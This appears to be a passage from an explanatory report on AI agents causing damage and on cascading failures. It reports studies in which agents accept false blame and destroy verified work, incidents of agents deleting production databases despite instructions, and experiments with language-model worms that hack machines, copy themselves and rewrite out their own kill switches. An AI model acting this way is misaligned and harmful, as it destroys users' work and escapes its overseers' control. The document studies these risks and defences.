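Weaker models mostly accepted the blame and acted on it. Stronger models did less damage overall, but when they did any, they had often already found and cited the evidence in favour of their work, as Opus 5 had in about 59% of its damaging runs. Some accusations were more effective than others. When the accusation was in the project's own files, agents accepted it and made the destructive change in 39.7% of runs. Of the kinds of pressure studied, complaints from someone in authority led to the heaviest damage.

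The software that gives a model tools and carries out its commands also affected how often the model did damage. Grok-4.5 did damage in 27.3% of runs in Claude Code and 43.1% in OpenCode, a rival program. It recognised the evidence about equally well in both, so the extra damage came from what it did afterwards.

Mao and colleagues then tried three ways of preventing the damage, using GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3 in four such programs. The first was an evidence rule, an instruction not to delete or reverse verified work without new evidence that the agent could check. The second was an approval gate, which blocked destructive commands until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed a second time. The third used the same gate but switched it on only when the recent transcript suggested that the agent was accepting false blame or ignoring evidence.

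| Condition | Runs in which the agent accepted blame | Runs with damage |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 39.4% | 41.9% |
| Evidence rule | 17.3% | 13.2% |
| Gate on all destructive commands | 23.1% | 11.9% |
| Gate only after warning signs | 18.5% | 10.8% |

The rule did the most to stop agents from accepting blame, while the gates did slightly more to prevent damage, which makes sense because a gate can stop a command even after the agent has been persuaded. But every accusation in the study is false, so an agent that never changed anything would get a perfect score. The results don't show how often these measures would stop an agent from fixing a real fault. Mao and colleagues suggest adding justified complaints to the test, which would help measure this.

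### Missing knowledge, or a push to finish?

Agents may do damage because they lack some fact and hold more permission than they need. Alternatively, something may push them to complete the task, so they act where a careful person would stop and ask. If missing knowledge is the main problem, an agent that has the relevant facts should stop, whereas an agent driven mainly to finish will often carry on anyway.

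The case of the 48,000 files fits the first reading almost perfectly. The script reportedly had a bug that an agent with no eagerness to finish could also have written. The PocketOS case is more mixed. The agent apparently believed that its command would affect only staging, which is an error of knowledge. But when it ran into a mismatch earlier, it had searched unrelated files for a key when it could have told someone about the problem. Better knowledge of Railway might have saved the database without changing that habit. In the Replit case, the agent had an explicit instruction not to proceed, so ignorance of what Lemkin wanted is a poor explanation.

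Excess permission can't explain why an agent chooses an action, but it strongly affects how much damage the action does. The three models that tried to send $5 million would have made the same choice with a full account, and the money wasn't lost only because the balance was too low.

The studies offer better evidence, most of which favours the second reading. In the AgentAbstain tasks where the warning sign appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had already received it in a tool's output. This suggests the second reading but doesn't settle it, since a model can receive a warning without grasping what it implies. The accusation study provides stronger evidence. Its strictest category requires the agent to have cited the evidence for its work before damaging it, and Opus 5 did this in 11.5% of all its runs.

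Even so, "a push to finish" may be too simple an explanation. An agent that breaks a working website because a manager complained may be deferring to the manager more than trying to finish a task. Both tendencies lead agents to act when it would be better to ask, and the study doesn't fully separate them.

Capable agents also differ in how readily they go ahead when they should hold back. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model in AgentAbstain that did better at holding back (79.0%) than at going ahead (76.5%). Newer Claude and Gemini models held back more reliably than older ones, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at completing tasks and worse at holding back. Given these differences, the tendency to go ahead seems more likely to depend on how developers train their models than to be an unavoidable result of capability. Liu and colleagues cite an argument by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian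 that evaluating agents only on whether they complete tasks builds in a bias towards compliance. This is plausible, but neither experiment varied the training, so neither tests it.

The evidence rule, a written instruction, cut damage by more than two thirds, which suggests that the push is often weak enough for a clear rule to overcome. PocketOS also had written rules, but its agent still deleted the database. The difference may be that the evidence rule described exactly the situation the agent would face, while PocketOS's rules warned against guessing in general and against destructive Git commands.

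On either reading, the agent need not have any goal beyond its current task. If the PocketOS deletion had worked as the agent apparently expected, it would only have gotten the agent past an error in a test environment.

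## How does one error spread through connected automated systems?

The rental companies that lost their bookings in the PocketOS deletion had never used the AI agent themselves, but they relied on a company that did, so the effects of one mistaken command reached their counters the next morning. An error can spread much further when machines pass it directly to other machines, often before anyone knows about it.

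The best-known theory of such accidents comes from Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999), first published in 1984, argues that small failures become serious when a system combines complex interaction with tight coupling.

Interactions are complex when parts of a system affect one another in ways that nobody planned or that operators rarely see. One of Perrow's examples is an oil tanker that scraped a submerged wreck near New Orleans. Oil seeped through the gash into the pump room, where the heat made it flow faster. It then leaked into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The water that the crew sprayed on the fire spread the oil. Nobody had designed a path from the oil tank to the engine room, so the crew had no reason to expect one.

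A system is tightly coupled when a fault in one part reaches the next before anyone can intervene. Its steps can't wait and must happen in a fixed order. It has little spare capacity, and the only useful backups are usually those its designers planned. In a loosely coupled system, people can pause the work, reorder it or improvise a substitute.

In a complex system, faults are hard to find, and tight coupling leaves operators too little time to look. Operators who act quickly may make things worse because they don't yet know what is wrong. Perrow calls these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare. Better design can make them rarer, as he thinks happened in air traffic control. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) recommends dividing systems into modules so that a failure in one does not bring down the others.

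### How far does a failure spread?

Perrow's theory explains why a failure might spread, but it gives no way to calculate how far. Engineers who study blackouts use a simple model for this, which Qi, Ju and Sun (2014) describe in *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes*. Each failed part causes a random number of further failures, which can cause more in turn, and the cascade ends when a round of failures causes no others. The key quantity is m, the average number of further failures that each failure causes.

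Suppose m is 0.5. One failure leads on average to half a failure in the next round, a quarter in the round after that, and so on:

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 2

Suppose each failure causes m further failures on average. If m is below 1, the cascade eventually dies out, and the average total, counting the first failure, is 1/(1 − m). When m is 0.5, for example, a thousand separate initial failures would lead to about two thousand in all. The average total rises steeply as m approaches 1. It is 10 when m is 0.9 and 100 when m is 0.99, so a small increase in how much parts depend on one another can make the average cascade ten times larger.

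If each failure causes more than one further failure on average, failures tend to multiply. When this average, m, is 1.5, the tenth round after the first failure contains about 58 new failures on average. The cascade can still die out early by chance, which happens about 42% of the time if the number of further failures each one causes follows a Poisson distribution, a common assumption in these models. Otherwise, it continues until no parts are left to fail or somebody stops it.

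Large cascades are also fairly common when m is exactly 1. In the model used in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020), the chance of a cascade reaching a given size then falls with the square root of that size, so a cascade is only ten times less likely to reach a size a hundred times larger, up to the limit set by the size of the system.

In *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data* (2017), Dobson, Carrington and colleagues estimated m for a real power grid. They used 10,942 automatic line outages that a North American utility had recorded over 14 years. They counted outages less than an hour apart as part of the same cascade, and within a cascade, a gap of more than a minute began a new round. On average, each outage led to 0.28 more, and 84% of cascades ended with the first round.

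The average m was 0.13 for cascades unrelated to weather and 0.55 for those involving bad weather. The 0.55 may be too high, because a storm can knock out several lines independently and this method counts the later ones as spread. Even so, m seems to depend on conditions, so a grid may contain failures less well in a storm than on a calm day.

The model leaves out speed. If m is 1.5, engineers have ten days before the round with 58 failures when each round takes a day, but only ten seconds when each round takes a second. In the model, failures also pass from part to part, whereas a software error can reach millions of machines in a single round.

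### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a brokerage that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market in 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, gives a detailed account in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

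The error began in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. While adding code for a new New York Stock Exchange service, Knight's programmers reused a switch that had turned on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, programmers had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, and nobody had tested the function since.

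In late July 2012, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused switch turned on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter.

The program turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 19,000 trades per order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

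From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30. Senior staff later saw a large position building up but could not quickly tell where it came from.

Staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, so orders arriving there also turned on Power Peg. Perrow's theory predicts this kind of mistake, since staff had to act before they understood the fault. The software nearly ruined the company even though it had no goals.

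### Checks and halts in the stock market

An SEC rule adopted in November 2010 should have stopped Knight's orders. It requires brokers to have automatic checks that block an order before it reaches the market if the order looks mistaken or would take the broker past a preset financial limit. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares built up, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop trading. At a steady rate, the positions would have grown by about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop could have acted almost immediately. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

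A false message can also set off trades that are individually valid. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index fell about 1% within minutes, then recovered soon after the agency and the White House denied the report. Some trading programs scan news automatically, which probably made the fall faster. The denial did not reverse the sales that people and programs had made while prices were low.

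Trading halts, or circuit breakers, are meant to limit such falls. The United States introduced market-wide halts after the crash of 1987 and tightened them after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Under the current rules, all trading normally stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close. It stops again if the fall reaches 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. Individual stocks also have price bands, and trading in a stock pauses if its price stays at the edge of its band.

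A trading halt loosens the coupling between systems by giving people time to find out whether a report is true or a program is faulty. But price moves trigger the halt, so it can miss errors that barely affect prices. The false tweet moved the market far too little to trigger a market-wide halt. The SEC identified price moves above 10% in only 37 of the 154 stocks in the Knight case. A check on the broker's own orders can catch an error before it affects prices and prevent trades that a halt would not undo.

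### CrowdStrike's faulty update

CrowdStrike's error reached many organisations at once, rather than multiplying inside one company as Knight's did. CrowdStrike's security software monitors customers' computers for attacks and receives frequent updates about new threats. According to the company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review* (2024), it released a faulty update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it 78 minutes later.

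CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to one part of the software that required 21 inputs and another that supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every earlier update accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never read it. The July update checked for a specific value there, and the software tried to read memory beyond the end of its list. Because the software ran in the core of the operating system, Windows crashed.

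CrowdStrike had checked the update with an automatic tool, but the tool was built on the assumption that all 21 values would be present. The company also sent the update without first trying it on a small share of customers' machines, a precaution it has since added.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Because many of the affected devices belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals, the disruption was much wider than that percentage suggests.

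*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on US hospitals by checking which of their internet services still responded. It found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. Of the 1,098 services that went down, the researchers classed 239 as directly relevant to patients, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring unborn babies. This method can show that a service stopped responding, but not whether staff had a workaround or whether any patient was harmed.

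CrowdStrike withdrew the file after little more than an hour, which protected computers that came online later but did not repair those that had already crashed. Tully and colleagues write that somebody needed direct access to each affected machine to fix it. About 58% of the hospital services whose recovery they timed came back within six hours, while 8% took more than two days. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows software was back online by 29 July, ten days after the mistake.

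### The Amazon Web Services outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. An outage in its Northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025 spread through a chain of services that depended on one another. The india.com report *Amazon’s AI coding assistant ‘not responsible’ for 13-hour AWS outage* lists Alexa, Fortnite and ChatGPT among the services it disrupted.

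AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how the disruption began. DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services use. They look up its address in a directory, which AWS updates automatically. One program writes plans for the directory, and three independent copies of another program apply them, so that a single failure won't stop the updates.

That night, one of the three copies was unusually slow. Another copy installed a newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow copy then replaced the newer plan with an old one, because it had checked the old plan's age much earlier and didn't check again. The cleanup deleted that old plan while it was in use, leaving DynamoDB with no address. The automatic system could not repair the record, so engineers repaired it by hand.

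Here a backup meant to make the system more reliable helped cause the failure. Perrow cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who argued that extra safety components can be a major source of failures because they add complexity.

DynamoDB's address disappeared at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, and engineers restored it at 2:25 a.m. By then, the trouble had spread to EC2, which rents out virtual computers. EC2 relies on DynamoDB for regular checks of its physical servers, and servers that missed their checks could not start new virtual computers. When DynamoDB returned, EC2 tried to reconnect to so many servers that attempts timed out and went back in the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and reconnecting all the servers took until 5:28 a.m.

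The delay had created a backlog of network settings, so some new virtual computers started without a working connection. Automatic health checks then treated healthy equipment as faulty, repeatedly removing it and putting it back. This overloaded the checking system and triggered another safeguard, which took more working capacity out of service. At 9:36 a.m., engineers switched that safeguard off.

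The main outage lasted about fourteen and a half hours, although engineers fixed the original fault in under three. Virtual computers that were already running before the fault kept working, which limited the outage. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, but updates to and from Virginia lagged.

Of these three failures, the AWS outage comes closest to what Perrow calls a normal accident. He reserves the term for cases in which everyone tries hard to be safe and unexpected interactions cause an accident anyway. Knight's and CrowdStrike's systems were also complex and tightly coupled, but both companies had skipped fairly ordinary precautions. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of Knight's servers could have prevented the event.

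### Have AI agents caused outages like these?

None of the three companies attributed its failure to an AI agent. The nearest reported case is a smaller AWS outage in December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times, in a report summarised by the technology news site The Decoder, that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a system that customers used. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed.

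Amazon disputes that AI was to blame. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, it called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. It told Reuters that the cause was user error, specifically badly configured access controls. It also described the event as extremely limited.

Both accounts could be true. The agent may have chosen the deletion, and an overly broad permission may have made it possible, as happened at PocketOS. Either way, the reports describe an interruption to one system, with no sign that it spread as the October outage did.

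AI played a different part in a series of US outages in November 2026, which affected flights, banks, Microsoft services and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA). *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a Washington Sun report that bank and NSA sources blamed hurried security updates. AI models had been finding serious flaws in software, and organisations rushed to fix them, sometimes overloading their own systems. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) also reports that some of these fixes caused failures. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) describes the outages as probably unconnected to one another.

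If the explanation about updates is right, Tangermann's headline puts too much blame on AI. The models supplied useful information, and people decided how fast to act on it. But the incident does show how an AI's output can lead to disruption without the AI touching the systems that fail.

### Would more agents make cascades worse?

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how one agent's mistake can become the next agent's input. The risk is greater when agents pass work along in ordinary language, which allows more kinds of error than a fixed format. It is also greater when agents lose track of the overall goal, because then nobody checks the result against it.

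In the cascade model, how far an error spreads depends on how well agents check the work they receive. Suppose each agent sends its work to four others, and each recipient has a 20% chance of accepting an error and passing it on. Each error then causes an average of m = 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 further errors, and one initial error leads to an average of five in all. If the chance rises to 30%, m becomes 1.2 and the error can spread through the whole system. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a modest loss of reliability could matter much more in a network of agents than in one agent working alone.

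Errors could also appear in many places at once. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that cascades are a particular danger when many applications rely on the same AI model. Every application could inherit a flaw in that model directly, so the failure would resemble CrowdStrike's update more than a chain of separate failures.

Some engineers want agents to respond to outages too. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) discusses Boris Tane's proposal to make agents the first responders, with a person called in only when the agents can't solve the problem. Hochstein compares this to automating a control system with what may be the most complex software people have ever built.

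Agents might well have helped in the earlier cases. One that read every error message could have noticed Knight's 97 emails, and one might have identified the directory fault sooner than AWS's engineers, who needed 50 minutes. But an agent that misunderstood the problem could also have removed the new code from Knight's seven working servers, as the staff did, only faster. Whether agents make cascades better or worse probably depends on how often they diagnose faults correctly and how much they can change before somebody checks.

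*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that applying Perrow's theory to a particular AI system requires an account of the interactions involved. Observing that agents are complex and connected is not enough to predict a disaster.

### Why did none of these become a catastrophe?

Much of what failed came back, but some effects were permanent.

| Event | What recovered | What did not |
|---|---|---|
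| Knight Capital, 2012 | The order system, once staff stopped it | More than $460 million, and other traders' deals at distorted prices |
| False AP tweet, 2013 | Share prices, within minutes | Sales made during the fall |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | About 99% of the affected software, within ten days | Cancelled flights and operations that hospitals could not perform on the day |
| AWS, 2025 | Most services within 15 hours, and the last affected data clusters after about 28 | Customers' failed calls and lost working time |

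Most of the money Knight lost went to other traders. Rescheduling a flight or an operation could compensate for the delay but not undo it.

The errors stayed below catastrophic scale partly because they mostly stopped machines from working and left their stored files intact. Each error also had a limited reach. CrowdStrike's update could not crash Mac or Linux computers, AWS's main failure was in one region, and Knight's faulty orders came from one firm. Beyond those limits, people could often use another system or wait.

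People could also cut off the source. Knight's staff eventually stopped the orders, and CrowdStrike withdrew its file. Neither error could copy itself to other systems as a worm does. The AWS outage continued after engineers repaired its source, but they could still slow incoming work and switch off the automatic safeguards that were making it worse.

These limits came from the particular faults and systems involved, so the next cascade may not be limited in the same way. CrowdStrike's update reached millions of computers in 78 minutes, and it would have reached them just as quickly if the fault had erased their disks. Recovery would then have depended on whether each organisation had a backup that the update could not reach.

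## Can self-copying code be recalled once it is released?

CrowdStrike could withdraw its faulty update because every copy came from the company's own servers. A worm copies itself, so it has no single source to switch off, and deleting the original does not stop it once it has reached a second machine. Stopping it requires finding every copy or closing the route by which it spreads, and there may not be time for either if the worm is fast.

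### How fast a worm spreads

A simple model of a worm's growth has one equation:

dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N)

Here I is the number of infected machines, N is the number the worm can infect, and dI/dt is the rate at which I grows. The constant b is the number of machines each infected one would infect per second if all the others were still clean. The part in brackets is the share of vulnerable machines that are still clean.

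At the start that share is almost 1, so the number of infections doubles every 0.693/b units of time (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2). Later, most attempts reach machines that already carry the worm, so growth levels off as I approaches N. A cascade of accidental failures can die out by itself, but in this model infected machines keep infecting others until no uninfected machines are left.

The Slammer worm, which attacked Microsoft's database software on 25 January 2003, followed this curve closely at first. Moore, Paxson and colleagues, in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, found that infections doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. That gives a b of about 0.082 per second, or one new infection every 12 seconds from each infected machine. They counted about 75,000 infected machines, which is a lower bound. Going from 1 machine to 75,000 takes 16.2 doublings:

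16.2 × 8.5 seconds ≈ 138 seconds, or about 2.3 minutes

This assumes the doubling never slows. If N is 75,000, the full equation gives 2.3 minutes for the worm to reach half of the machines and 2.7 minutes to reach 90%.

The real worm took longer, though it still infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It slowed down because its own traffic clogged the networks. Early on, each infected machine sent about 4,000 probes a second in search of others. At that rate, 75,000 machines would have sent 300 million a second, but the measured total peaked at about 55 million after roughly three minutes. By then, many connections had no capacity left, and some networks had failed under the load. The equation treats b as a constant, but this congestion reduced it.

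The Slammer worm carried no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic alone caused flight cancellations and put cash machines out of action. *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003) reports that it also disrupted data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre near Seattle. Many sites began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, which relieved the congestion but prevented few infections, because nearly every vulnerable machine already had the worm. Microsoft had released a patch six months before the outbreak.

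Slammer was at least easy to notice. Moore and colleagues point out that a more sophisticated worm could have stopped sending probes after ten minutes and stayed dormant on 75,000 machines. Identifying the attack would then probably have taken hours or days, and some copies might never have been found.

### Three earlier attempts to stop a worm

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released one of the first internet worms in November 1988. He apparently meant it to spread quietly and do no damage. Each copy checked whether a machine already had the worm, but Morris expected administrators to fake a "yes", so he made the worm install itself anyway one time in seven. That was far too often, and copies built up until perhaps 6,000 machines, or a tenth of the internet at the time, stopped working. Within hours of the release, Morris and a friend arranged for an anonymous message explaining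 how to stop the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late to help.

WannaCry, a worm that spread in May 2017, encrypted files and demanded payment to unlock them. It hit hundreds of thousands of computers within days and disrupted hospitals in Britain. It might have hit many more, but each copy first tried to contact a particular web address and shut itself down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the address on the first day to study the worm, and found that he had stopped most of its spread.

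The WannaCry kill switch worked only because the worm's creators had put it there, for reasons that remain unclear. It did nothing for computers whose files were already encrypted. Other people could also edit the code, and altered versions appeared within days.

NotPetya followed in June 2017. Attackers hid it in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used, and several Western governments blamed Russian military intelligence. It soon spread far beyond Ukraine, to the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and even Rosneft, a Russian state oil company. If Ukraine was the intended target, the attackers could not keep the worm there. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of more than $10 billion in damage worldwide.

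NotPetya looked like WannaCry and also demanded money, but paying could not bring the files back because the attackers had no working way to unlock them. Maersk lost almost every copy of the directory that controlled who could log in to its network. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken the machine offline before the worm reached it, and the company used that copy to rebuild its network.

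### The ChainDrop worm of August 2026

Today's worms can also spread through the channels developers use to share code. One of the largest is npm, a public library of JavaScript software. Developers publish packages there, and other people's programs download them automatically, often without anyone checking what has changed.

On 4 August 2026, attackers who had taken over a developer's account published versions of 11 packages that contained a worm. When someone installed one, the worm collected passwords and keys from their machine. If it found a key for publishing on npm, it added itself to the packages that key could publish, and then spread to anyone who installed them.

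According to the first-hand count in *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026), written for the security company StepSecurity, the worm reached 444 packages and 2,212 versions of them in under four hours. The attackers poisoned 11 of the packages themselves, and the worm poisoned the other 433. The first of those 433 appeared about three minutes after the attackers released their version of keyv, a popular package for storing data.

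Other counts differ. Microsoft reports more than 400 packages in its own analysis. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* counts versions as packages in its headline. The article itself quotes the security company Aikido as finding 868 packages in 1,381 versions. A single package can have dozens of versions, and SecurityWeek explains that the worm republished many old ones.

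That doesn't explain every difference, since Aikido found more packages than StepSecurity but fewer versions. A later count could explain the extra packages but not the lower number of versions, so the two companies probably used different counting rules. Likhith's figures have the advantage of a stated cut-off, 18:10 UTC on the first day, though he warns that the total was still rising.

The number of infected machines is much less certain. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) gives the packages' normal install figures, not the number of people who installed a poisoned version. Programs normally download keyv about 154 million times a week, and the poisoned version was the default for about 100 minutes. At a steady rate, that would be roughly 1.5 million downloads in that time, but many would have been requests for older, clean versions.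 Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, detected the worm running in ten separate environments, but this count includes only those its own tools could see.

The response was fast by most standards. A public warning appeared 43 minutes after the poisoned version of keyv did, and npm began removing packages about 20 minutes later. By early evening, all 11 original packages were back to safe versions, but the default download for at least two other packages was still a version the worm had poisoned.

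Late that day, Unit 42 saw the attackers redirect the running copies to a new collection point for stolen data, without having to update the worm itself. The same kind of remote control could in principle be used to stop a worm, but only by the people who have that control, and these attackers had no wish to stop theirs.

### What can be repaired afterwards?

The owner of an infected machine can usually restore it fully by erasing it and reinstalling everything from a clean source, though this may take days across a large company. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) recommends this for systems that installed ChainDrop.

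Stolen secrets are harder to deal with, because replacing a key helps only if its owner learns of the theft and acts before the thief does, and many owners don't. An earlier wave of Shai-Hulud, the family of worms that includes ChainDrop, exposed about 400,000 secrets in late 2025. Xcitium's *Shai-Hulud NPM Malware Attack Exposes 400,000 Secrets and Underscores Supply Chain Risks* (2025), citing the security company Wiz, reports that more than 60% of the stolen npm keys still worked in early December.

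Even replacing keys may be risky if the worm is still running. *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026) warned that cancelling a stolen key could trigger a destructive part of ChainDrop. Unit 42 found the installer for that part in its sample but nothing that would run it, so the danger may have been smaller than it first seemed. Cleaning the machine first and then replacing its keys from a different, clean computer avoids the problem either way.

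A company can replace stolen passwords quickly, but it can't give its customers new medical histories or make a competitor forget a stolen design. Unit 42 found 453 public code repositories that matched the worm's pattern for storing stolen data. Those repositories are now gone, but anyone who copied their contents before then still has the copies.

Destroyed data can be restored only from a copy that the worm did not reach. Maersk had one by luck. Encrypted data also has to be restored from such a copy unless somebody obtains the key. The same attack can therefore cause temporary disruption at one organisation and permanent data loss at another.

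The worm's own code also survives the cleanup. The first Shai-Hulud worm appeared in September 2025 and compromised more than 500 packages, according to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. According to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025), quick action by GitHub, which owns npm, and by volunteer developers prevented an endless stream of further attacks.

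That outbreak ended, but removing every running copy of a worm does not stop someone from releasing it again. According to TechRadar, people who claimed to belong to a criminal group published this worm's source code in May 2026 and invited others to modify it. Several copycat worms followed, including ChainDrop. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that an already documented version appeared in four new npm releases in September, after an absence of 111 days.

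Delaying updates is one of the more promising defences. GitHub's automatic update tool now waits until a new release is three days old before proposing it, except for security fixes. The best-known packages that ChainDrop compromised were back to normal within hours, so a three-day wait would have kept the compromised versions out of projects that relied on this tool. It would not have helped anyone who installed a package by hand. A delay also works only if someone else finds the problem during the wait, as automatic scanners quickly did in this case.

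### Worms that carry an AI model

ChainDrop was less than a megabyte, far too small to contain a language model, and it spread by a method its creators had chosen in advance. WannaCry also spread by a preset method, which is why a patch for one flaw could largely contain it. Guan and colleagues wanted to know whether a worm could instead work out its own way to break into each machine it reached.

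Researchers built a worm around an openly available language model from 2025 that runs on a single high-end graphics processor. They released it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including servers, workstations and small connected devices. Nobody intervened after the launch. On average, the worm gained full control of 23.1 machines (70%) and installed working copies of itself on 20.4 (62%). In two runs, the copying reached a seventh generation.

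The network was deliberately vulnerable. Every machine had at least one planted weakness and could reach every other machine, and none ran antivirus software. The researchers also didn't build the worm to hide. The results therefore don't show how it would perform on a defended company network, where only some machines are vulnerable and someone monitors for attacks.

In the main runs, the worm also did not have to install the model on the machines it captured, which is a difficult step. To save equipment, the researchers let all the copies use a shared pool of processors. They tested installation separately, and it worked in 22 of 32 attempts.

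Even so, the experiment suggests that two older ways to stop a worm, including patching, may become less reliable. The researchers included three flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. Given the published descriptions, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. If one flaw had been patched, the worm would simply have searched for another. Only 44% of all its attempts to take over a machine succeeded, but when one copy failed, others came back and tried again.

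The other way to recall the code is a kill switch inside it. The worm rewrote parts of its own program several times after an attempt failed, so the researchers concluded that they couldn't trust any safeguard within its reach and enforced containment from outside the simulated machines. WannaCry's switch worked because every copy ran the same fixed check. A worm that edits itself might remove such a check because it blocked what the worm was doing, without any intention of escaping.

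No company could switch off the model, because it ran on hardware the researchers controlled and, in a real attack, would run on stolen hardware. Cleaning only some of the machines would not stop the code, because the remaining copies could reinfect them.

However, this worm was slow. It took about five days to reach half of a 33-machine network because each target required hundreds of calls to the model, whereas Slammer could have reached half of 75,000 machines in less than three minutes. Five days is long enough for people who are looking to notice and respond, though Guan and colleagues expect the time to shrink as models and hardware improve. They recommend dividing networks into small sections, checking every request for access and installing patches automatically. Dividing networks seems especially useful because it limits the worm's spread however clever its attacks are.

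In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues tested a related ability in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told models to break into a deliberately weak server and set up a working copy of a model there. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs, excluding those in which it refused, although it copied a different, openly available model because it has no access to its own weights. Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in 6%. Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller model, copied itself in 33% of runs. In one demonstration, it spread through three further machines in three countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes from a single instruction. The researchers had prepared each target, and they did not test whether any model would do this unprompted.

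In October, Anthropic published its own study, in which a model called GLM-5.2 spread to all eight devices in a simulation in four of five trials (张, 2026, *AI蠕虫带来网络安全新挑战，或能自主部署、复制并在智能设备间传播*, in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*). The researchers also ran a mid-sized model across 15 cheap television boxes. It produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, so a 300-token reply would take about 13 minutes. That speed is close to useless in practice, but the test shows that a worm might not need expensive hardware.

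Anthropic said that no complete malicious program of this kind had yet appeared, but warned that small models might be able to copy themselves unaided by the end of 2026. Wang Liejun, a security expert whom Zhang interviewed, thought such worms could barely spread for now but took the long-term risk seriously.

These worms may also have to copy several gigabytes of model files to each device they infect, millions of times more than Slammer's 376 bytes. Anthropic suggests that internet providers watch for such transfers between devices that rarely communicate, then isolate the devices and tell their owners. This could work well against early versions, but it would be less effective if models keep getting smaller, or on networks where people move large files all day.

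### One step for whoever releases it

People released the code in all the real outbreaks described here, and researchers told the models to spread in the experiments. But starting a worm takes only one action, which an AI agent could also take.

Suppose that a myopic agent, with a discount factor of 0, had launched the worm in one of Guan and colleagues' trials. The launch is a single command, and any reward for it might arrive as soon as the program starts. The agent would give no weight to the following seven days when choosing whether to launch. Its myopia would not limit what the worm did in that time, because the worm would run without further instructions from the agent. Switching the agent off would not stop the worm, even if the agent did not resist, just as Morris could not stop his worm in 1988 after he changed his mind.

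A short-sighted agent could release code that is far better at planning than the agent itself. Slammer did no planning and picked its targets at random, but the worm in the 2026 trials planned its attacks, kept notes on what had failed, passed stolen passwords between copies and divided up targets so that two copies would not attack the same machine.

The worm kept up an attack for a week, although no single call to the language model ran the whole campaign. One call proposed a plan, another checked it against earlier failures, another chose the next command, and another summarised the result. Ordinary software stored the findings and passed them to later calls, sometimes dozens of steps later. None of these calls seems to need a goal that extends beyond its own task.

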